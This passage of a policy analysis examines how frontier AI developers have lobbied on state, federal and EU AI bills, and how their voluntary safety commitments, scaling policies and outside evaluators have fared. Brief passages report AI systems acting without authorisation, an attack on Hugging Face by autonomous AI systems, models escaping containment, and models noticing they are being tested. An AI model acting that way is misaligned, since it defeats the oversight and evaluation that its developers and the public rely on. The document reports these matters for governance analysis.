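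Other changes weakened the bill less than their wording suggests. One replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough with "reasonable care" by the developer, so a careful developer with a dangerous model might meet the new standard but not the old one. However, the final bill kept a separate ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) still told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", which is hard to reconcile with the bill's repeated requirement of reasonable care.

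In some ways the final bill was stronger than the June draft. It moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026. It also required developers to publish their protocols, with some redactions, whereas the draft required them only to send a copy to the new division. Journalists, rivals and researchers could have compared the protocols, and an employee could have reported a company that ignored its own. This would have partly made up for the loss of an expert regulator.

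The amendments reduced the burden on large developers, but they made the largest cuts to the provisions meant to help newcomers, removing most of what the bill offered these future competitors. They dropped uniform pricing and reduced the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, to a study that would go ahead only if the legislature paid for it. Eight groups, including the R Street Institute, complained in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that the cluster "may never see the light of day".

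The concessions did little to win support. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* reported that Wiener made them partly to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google, but OpenAI formally opposed the bill six days later. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of Congress thanked him for the changes but said the bill still had substantial problems. The Chamber of Commerce said no amount of fine-tuning could fix it.

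The state senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May but the final bill by only 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The lobbying campaign had grown between the two votes, so the concessions may have prevented a worse result. But Anthropic was the only company the bill would have covered whose position they clearly changed, and it had offered to change its position before Wiener amended anything.

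## What frontier developers have lobbied for elsewhere

The letters about SB 1047 are unusual because they are public. Most lobbying happens through meetings and draft bills that outsiders never see, so researchers often have to ask the people who were lobbied what companies asked for.

### What interviews and public comments can show

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* is based on 17 interviews, one of them with a group, that Wei and colleagues held in January and February 2024. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

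| Channel | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Taking part in policymaking directly, for example by lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for the industry | 7 |
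| Media capture | Influencing journalists, who then influence officials | 7 |

This ranking shows what experts noticed, which may differ from what works. Few people would see a private request to delete a clause, but it could matter more than a year of speeches. The list may also have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, so they would probably disagree about what counts as capture. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some companies and investors that accuse others of capture.

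Their remedies, such as independent research funding and procedural safeguards, would make officials less dependent on companies but would not help the public find out what a particular company had asked for.

Public comments are easier to study. When a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information, anyone can reply in writing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, then removed short, duplicate and mass-produced ones, leaving 2,664. It used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited.

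Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. This is the opposite of what we should see if companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues concluded that there was little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

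That correction is useful, but it concerns the supply of evidence, not its influence. A frontier developer can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anyone, and an agency might value that more than 40 footnotes. Earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues also found that businesses influence final rules more than others do. Companies are also unlikely to make embarrassing requests on a public website.

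### What OpenAI asked of the European Union

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act was an early example of a developer asking for different things in public and in private. In May 2023, Sam Altman recommended licensing to the US Senate. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon took this back.

The next month, *Time* magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials the year before. Legislators were considering amendments that could have put general-purpose systems in the Act's high-risk category, which carries strict duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

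The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 gave developers of general-purpose models a separate, shorter set of duties instead of treating the models as high-risk by default. OpenAI may have contributed to this, but it is hard to know how much, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar treatment.

OpenAI's position was defensible. Altman had also told the senators that existing models did not need a licence, so he did not contradict the paper outright. But he publicly asked for strict rules on future systems, while his company asked for lighter rules on its current products in a paper it had not published. Those lighter rules would have helped every developer of general-purpose models, including OpenAI's rivals, so the request is a poor example of moat-building.

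Other companies made similar requests. A researcher at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to widen the Act's exemption for open-source software and to raise the computing threshold for advanced models. Both changes would have left fewer developers with heavy duties.

### Who backed and fought the state laws

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. TechCrunch reported that Meta and OpenAI had lobbied against it. In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

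OpenAI had already done both, so its proposal would have required nothing new of it. The proposal would also have let companies satisfy a state law through agreements they had entered voluntarily. California adopted a much narrower version, which lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own.

SB 53 turned out to require little of companies that want to do the minimum. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety framework in general terms, even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. California has no realistic way to make xAI publish as much as its competitors do. Musk supported SB 1047, so xAI's minimal framework is some evidence that public support for regulation is a poor predictor of how a company will behave under it.

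New York's RAISE Act reversed the usual positions. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who sponsored it, replied that it did not apply to small companies. Bores was right, because the original act had a $100 million threshold. Andreessen Horowitz had made much the same mistake about SB 1047.

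The technology industry lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken the act, and she obtained large changes before signing it in December. The original would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The amended act dropped the ban and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. These changes helped every large developer, and the switch to a revenue threshold also spared some of their best-funded challengers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the act after it was amended.

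Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the bill before the legislature passed it in May. Within a year, OpenAI had gone from opposing a disclosure law to supporting a stricter law.

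The developers that endorsed SB 315 probably gave up little by doing so. Under the law, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who must have "demonstrated competence" and follow generally accepted standards. Bullock thinks the law is well designed for a state, but he points out that it does not explicitly let Illinois write more detailed rules. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A company that expected a lenient audit could support the law without caring much about safety, although it would still be accepting a duty it could not drop when its plans changed.

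A proposed Massachusetts bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI about it. Anthropic presumably supports the bill, since it has proposed independent evaluations itself. If so, it is backing a tighter timetable than it proposed in its own June framework, where it asked for a risk report every six months. OpenAI supported audits in Illinois but evidently does not support every audit bill.

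### The campaign to override state law

A company can avoid fighting state bills by persuading Congress to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state rules in return for the companies' voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Republicans in Congress then tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to support the ban.

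Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium and called for a federal transparency law instead. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that large technology companies would keep pushing for freedom from state rules.

Amodei's critics thought he was underestimating the downsides of letting states act. *Reason* quoted Matthew Mittelsteadt, who argued that 50 state transparency laws would be a burden and could "actually make models less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which advocates for new technology, said many state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and criminal penalties. He thought the real choice was between a federal transparency rule and intrusive state laws.

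Chilson's argument has some merit, because conflicting state definitions would add to the fixed cost of compliance. But the 2025 moratorium contained no federal transparency rule. It would have removed state laws and replaced them with almost nothing, which is closer to corrosive capture than to a moat.

Its supporters tried again that winter by attaching preemption to the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, thought this was unlikely to work because an ordinary bill needs several Democratic senators' votes to overcome a filibuster. The attempt failed, and President Trump turned to his executive order.

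By June 2026, OpenAI had published its own federal framework, in which it called for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models, and better national defences against biological and cyber attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised the plan as a list of obligations that was "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, companies cannot publish comparable reports until someone decides what the reports must measure. A framework with many requirements can therefore have very little effect for years.

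### Lobbying and campaign money

According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them.

In federal filings for 2024, Meta reported spending $24.4 million on lobbying, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta's total includes lobbying on privacy, children's safety and other issues, so it overstates what the company spent on AI. The figures don't separate spending to strengthen bills from spending to weaken them.

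Election spending is a little easier to interpret. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. Meta created its own committees and put $20 million into one for California elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

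Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, chose Bores, the sponsor of RAISE, as its first target when he ran for Congress. A committee linked to Public First Action, which Anthropic funded, spent money to support him. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models and would benefit from many of the same barriers. If the leading developers mainly wanted to shut out competitors, they would have had little reason to fight each other over Bores.

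Anthropic's donation fits the defence of safety advocacy better than its opponents' donations do. But the donation could also have won the company allies in Congress, and $20 million is a small sum for a frontier developer.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Two members of the House made the most serious attempt at a federal law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had wanted stricter oversight, and she agreed to override state laws after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. They published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced a bill based on it, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

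Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI. Much of its transparency section came almost word for word from SB 53, but the draft also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for the documents that companies publish, so the department could have rejected a safety framework as thin as xAI's. CAISI would have received $100 million a year and licensed the outside auditors, with the power to make rules about their conflicts of interest and revoke their licences.

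In exchange, the draft would have blocked for three years any state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No earlier preemption law uses that phrase, so nobody could be sure which state laws would survive. Bullock thought Congress should not pass the draft without narrowing it.

He also found a gap in its enforcement. CAISI could punish a developer for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but a developer that hired an auditor and provided its records might not have to act on what the auditor found. The bill's strength was that an agency could tighten the rules as it learned more.

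### What Anthropic privately proposed

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. A company spokesperson defended the bill, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft supposedly turned the company's June framework into legislative language.

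| Question | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked draft | The Obernolte–Trahan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate a developer? | Government testers, or private ones that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Private evaluators that meet federal standards and hold a licence |
| When can the government stop a model? | Several possible grounds, including an inadequate evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | Only for a foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold, and only through a court | The June version had no clear power to make a developer fix the problems an auditor found |
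| Can an agency strengthen the standards later? | Left to legislators | No | Yes |
| What happens to state laws? | States keep an important role | Frontier safety laws fall, and states may not suspend models over catastrophic risk | Frontier safety laws fall |

Under the blocking procedure, an evaluator would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, according to 陈 (2026), *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese analysis of the press reports. The risk would have had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of its developer's control, and meet a threshold of $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. Commerce would then have had to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

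Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that Commerce would need to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

The draft would also have allowed only Commerce to start this process. 陈 reports that it barred other federal departments and officials from unilaterally halting the development, release or internal use of a frontier model.

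Hashim thought the draft's rules on companies' security were better than those in the FRONTIER Act, and that the draft dealt with automated AI research and with models that escape containment. Automated research was one of the four dangers in the June framework, but the draft did not make it a ground for blocking a model. The draft would also have required developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.

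### Why safety advocates objected

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim reports that Calvin noticed it would require a judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use.

Suppose that blocking a model for ten days would cost its developer and customers $500 million, and that leaving it in use carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss from leaving it in use is $1 billion, so a judge who weighed both sides would block it, but one who followed the draft's list might not. That judge might also doubt that such an unlikely disaster was imminent. In practice, Commerce would describe the disaster in its petition and the judge could hardly ignore it, but the draft's wording would still favor the developer.

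Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder to restrict a model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. This is the most damaging criticism because a weak federal power, which would be an improvement if added to existing law, could leave the public worse off if it replaced stronger powers.

Charlie Bullock objected to the self-certified evaluators, who would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available". His criticism of Illinois's law applies more strongly to Anthropic's draft, because Illinois at least requires competent auditors and other states could pass stricter laws, whereas only Congress could have raised the draft's standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, said that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal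 system "that can evolve in time".

The draft was also poorly timed for a company that says the danger is growing. Anthropic was still circulating it in September, when Amodei publicly called for slowing frontier AI development. The FRONTIER Act predated that summer's incidents of AI systems acting without authorisation. Hashim argued that stronger bills had since become politically possible and that passing a weak one could use up the opportunity.

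### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino replied for Anthropic within days. In his statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he said the company had always wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that the draft preserved state liability law and child protection.

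*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the planned changes, which would answer some of the complaints about preemption. Anthropic promised them after the public had seen the text, and it is impossible to know whether it would have made the same changes if Politico had not published that text.

Cimino said the harm threshold came directly from California law. The numbers did, but SB 53 uses them to decide which risks a company must assess and report. The draft used them to decide when the government could stop a model, and also required the danger to be imminent. A threshold can be far too high for that purpose even if it works well for deciding which risks to study. 陈 observes that no publicly known AI safety incident had reached the draft's threshold.

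Cimino compared the proposed court-ordered block to the emergency powers in workplace-safety law. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace-safety regulator can get a temporary order without first notifying the company, which stops the danger while the case is argued. He thought the government needed to be able to act at least that fast on AI, because some mistakes with frontier models could be permanent. Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.

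He also said the blocking power would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. This is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on unilateral action by other departments, unless the draft made an exception for those powers. Whether the government could still use export controls matters because it had already used them to take one of Anthropic's models off the market.

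On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department prohibited Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, one of its most capable models. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. The department used a law not designed for AI and gave the company no formal chance to contest the decision beforehand. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards.

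A company that had just been through this might well want a judge, a written standard and a single responsible department. Mowshowitz, a critic of the draft, agrees that a formal procedure with a quick appeal would be much better than what happened to Fable 5. He objects that Anthropic seemed to worry more that the government could enforce rules against it than that the government would be unable to enforce rules against anyone.

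### What the companies have asked for since

On 30 November, Amodei published a much stricter plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and limits on the pace of frontier development.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei now wants government agencies, or testers they license, to examine frontier models. Under his proposal, the government could block an internal training run as well as a release, and a qualified agency could stop a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, even without an imminent danger. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from liability. Several of these proposals reverse the leaked draft.

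Amodei kept one concern from the draft, that officials should follow a defined procedure and not make what he calls arbitrary, secretive decisions. This suggests a company can ask for protection from arbitrary government without asking for evaluators that certify themselves.

The politics had also changed. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that their leaders wanted to pass an AI bill. A cynic would say that Anthropic asked for little when it expected Republicans to write the law and for more when it expected Democrats to. A more charitable explanation is that it asks for what it thinks Congress might pass. Even that counts against the draft, because the FRONTIER Act, which had stronger rules for evaluators, already had a Republican sponsor.

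In an essay OpenAI published the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh points out that they gave the government no role in enforcing those limits. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023 and a stronger federal testing body in June 2026, and it now asks for limits without saying who would enforce them. Its public requests have changed so much that its private lobbying could match them only by changing too.

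### Which charge fits the record

The regulatory moat charge fits this record worst. 陈 argues that Anthropic's draft would let existing companies adapt cheaply while newcomers faced high entry costs. But he also says that most startups fall below the coverage thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, and counts only five companies above them. The proposed rules would do little to keep out a well-funded challenger, since self-certified evaluators would be cheap and a blocking power that the government can rarely use would deter few investors.

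Most of the other requests would also have benefited rivals. OpenAI's paper to the EU, the lobbying against RAISE and the campaign for a moratorium all aimed to reduce regulatory duties across the industry.

The charge that best fits the industry as a whole is that it seeks weak rules for everyone. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each lobbied against binding rules or for federal preemption, sometimes while telling the public that they supported regulation. The main evidence against this charge is OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, though that evidence is weaker because the law lets each company choose its auditor.

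Anthropic's record is different. It supported SB 53 and SB 315, opposed the moratorium when several of its largest competitors were lobbying for it, and paid for political opposition to Leading the Future. A company that wanted weak rules above all would have done none of this. But Anthropic asked for different things in its private draft than it did in public, and its defenders should accept that a company's private and public requests ought to match.

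Protection from arbitrary government best explains most of the draft, including the independent judge, the strict standard of proof and the limits on other departments. It may even explain the self-certified evaluators, since a hostile Commerce Department could refuse to license anyone it disliked. It does not explain why state legislatures and courts should lose the power to suspend a dangerous model. Whatever Anthropic intended, the same provisions would also protect reckless companies from officials acting fairly.

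None of this amounts to capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because Congress has not passed the draft. The changes to RAISE come closer to meeting that standard, because industry lobbied for a weaker law and got one. Proving capture would still require showing that the original served the public better and that the lobbying caused the change.

### What companies could disclose

Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took or what wording it wanted. The most useful addition would be a requirement from Congress that companies publish any draft bill or amendment they give to a legislator, with the date, within a few weeks. Trade associations would have to do the same and name the members that asked for each change, since a company could otherwise send its least popular requests through them.

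Researchers could then compare the clauses. Requests for lower coverage thresholds, or for duties that open-weight developers cannot meet, would support the charge that companies want a regulatory moat. If companies mostly asked for higher harm thresholds and weaker evaluators, that would strengthen the charge that they want weak rules. A company worried about arbitrary government decisions would ask for appeals and deadlines but would not try to change the safety duties.

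Political nonprofits should also have to name their large donors. Public First Action does not have to, so the public knows about Anthropic's $20 million donation because the company announced it.

Anthropic has promised to revise its draft. Without waiting for a law, it could publish the new version alongside the leaked one when it sends the revision to Congress. OpenAI, Google and Meta could publish their drafts too.

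## Whether voluntary commitments and outside evaluators bind the companies

A company's promises are easier to check than its lobbying because they are public. The leading developers have made two main sets of promises to governments, and most have also written their own safety frameworks. These commitments partly make up for the lack of a law if they have changed what the companies do, but critics have some reason to call them safety-washing if their main effect has been to make a law look unnecessary.

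### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments at the White House. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined the next July. They promised to:

- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
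- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish what their models can and cannot do safely;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the July promises covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 had no obligations under them. The companies also said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

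In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say what level of severe risk it would find intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. But each company chose its own level, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

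Some companies were soon late in publishing safety documents. xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit, then missed its own May deadline for the final version, which it published in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul, which Google denied.

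### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to find out whether companies had kept them. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched for evidence on all 16 companies up to the end of 2024, counting only what the companies had published themselves and ignoring leaks and news reports. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what was required, and 0 otherwise.

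The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83.3 percent, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, so a zero does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored badly. Publishing a detailed account of how it catches disloyal employees might also help a thief. Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made the promises publicly and say they favour transparency, and that most could disclose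 something without weakening security. That is a good reason to mark the companies down for accountability, but scores based on disclosure are a poor measure of conduct. Some of the zeros on model weights also mean little, because several signatories hardly develop models.

A high score also may not mean that the commitment changed what a company did. OpenAI, for example, would surely have done some safety research without promising the White House anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, partly to show what they did differently because of it. They also want future commitments to be more precise, better suited to each kind of company, and publicly verifiable.

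*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, graded twelve of the frameworks that followed the Seoul commitments on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capabilities at which the company would pause development, although those commitments were supposed to produce something close to that. The scores measure the documents, so a company with careful engineers but a vague framework would have scored badly.

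### How the frameworks changed under pressure

Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, contained the best-known promise of this kind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

The company began to loosen the policy well before it dropped that promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the main steps. In October 2024 the company moved from full rounds of tests every three months to every six, because frequent testing was crowding out better testing. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its next security standard did not have to stop sophisticated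 insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the biological threat in question came from large numbers of people using unguarded models, not from a few employees with stolen weights. This may be right, but eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the pause with promises that depend on competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

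| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

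The table leaves out the situation Anthropic says it changed the policy to prepare for, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that situation, the company promises to publish a report in which it admits when its models pose significant risks, compares them with competitors' models, and describes what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that chooses some of the directors, must approve the report.

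Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the danger thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that they were harmless, but passing did not prove them dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before the trial ended. Second, Washington had turned against regulation. Third, the later safeguards looked nearly impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic could have defined them weakly enough to pass easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

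Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. The company's defenders can point out that it changed the promise before it applied, and that since October 2024 the policy had let Anthropic consider lowering its requirements if a less careful rival passed the same threshold. But a promise to pause is only worth something if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it foresaw that situation. The critics seem right about the pause, even though the new policy requires the company to publish more than the old one did.

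By the spring of 2025, the three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all reserved the right to relax or forgo some precautions if rivals did not take similar ones. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted similar ones. In April, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

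The safeguards that companies keep can also fail. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain its filters against help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the filters and the logging for outside contractors. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors and used this access. The company had Claude check the chats, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The public knows about the failure because Anthropic disclosed it in one of the risk reports that the new policy requires. This is an argument for the reports, but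 the company had to discover the failure itself.

### From promise to law

SB 53 turned part of this voluntary system into law. A large developer in California must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for this law, New York's RAISE Act and the European rules. Anthropic's "race to the top" was supposed to turn voluntary commitments into law in roughly this way.

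However, each company decides most of what its framework contains, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic also handles its legal duties partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily violate SB 53. The law may even discourage ambitious promises, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to write a vague one, as xAI did.

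Voluntary promises probably did more to shape AI laws than to delay them. Californian legislators required roughly what the leading companies were already doing, and left out the liability and audits that the companies had never promised. Some evidence does suggest that promises delay legislation. OpenAI used the White House commitments against SB 1047, and in 2025 it offered the federal government voluntary cooperation in return for protection from state laws. But California's legislature passed SB 1047 anyway, and the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after most of the big American developers had signed the White House commitments. Congress has passed no comparable law, though party politics explains that at least as well as the promises do.

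### Evaluators inside the companies

Neither a promise nor a disclosure law helps much if only the company knows whether it is complying. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the safety lab Apollo Research, explains that such tests fall short because a model can do damage inside the company months earlier, the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model, and the model may notice that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems.

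In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary pledges that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that a team from METR, the nonprofit Joe Benton had joined after leaving Anthropic, now had this access. The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). This is a change from the terms of METR's earlier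 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which let Anthropic block the review entirely, though Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

On 5 November, METR published a harder test of the arrangement, an examination of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It used a private version of the company's August risk report and other internal data. In the public version, Anthropic had written that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly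 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A measurement of 1.97 is hardly different from 2. But Anthropic had defined a highly capable model by two years of progress in one, so a company that prefers not to reach that line has a reason to round down. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, which is good evidence that the evaluators were free to contradict the company.

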